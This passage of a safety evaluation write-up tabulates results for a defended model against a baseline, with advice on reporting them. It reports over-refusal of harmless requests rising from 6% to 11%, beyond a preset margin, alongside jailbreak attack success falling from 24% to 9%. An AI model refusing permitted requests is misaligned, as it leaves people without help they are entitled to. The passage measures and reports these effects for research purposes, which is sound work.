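| Attack success, all subjects (lower) | 1,000 | 24.0% | 9.0% | 15.0 better (11.8 to 18.2 better) | 0 | Improved |
| Attack success, chemical weapons (lower) | 200 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 worse (7.1 worse to 1.1 better) | 1 | Unclear |
| Over-refusal (lower) | 2,000 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 5.0 worse (6.7 to 3.3 worse) | 2 | Exceeds margin |
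| Truthful answers (higher) | 800 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 worse (5.8 worse to 3.8 better) | 3 | Unclear |
| Maths accuracy (higher) | 1,300 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.0 better (2.5 worse to 4.5 better) | 3 | Within margin |
| Dropped: resisting sycophancy (higher) | 300 | 55.0% | 48.0% | 7.0 worse (15.0 worse to 1.0 better) | 3 | Dropped because the answer key had errors |

There was a good reason to drop the sycophancy test, but the paper still reports its result. Readers can discount the score and still see that the test should be repeated with a corrected answer key. The intervals cover only the choice of prompts, so a note should give the number of times the model was trained and how much the results varied between training runs. Bolding the best score in each row would add little, since the last column already marks the regression.

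An abstract could report: "Attack success fell from 24% to 9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 11%, exceeding the two-point limit we set in advance." It could not yet state that the defence is safe for questions about chemical weapons. If the true rate is 3% for both models, an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss would require about 4,600 prompts per model.
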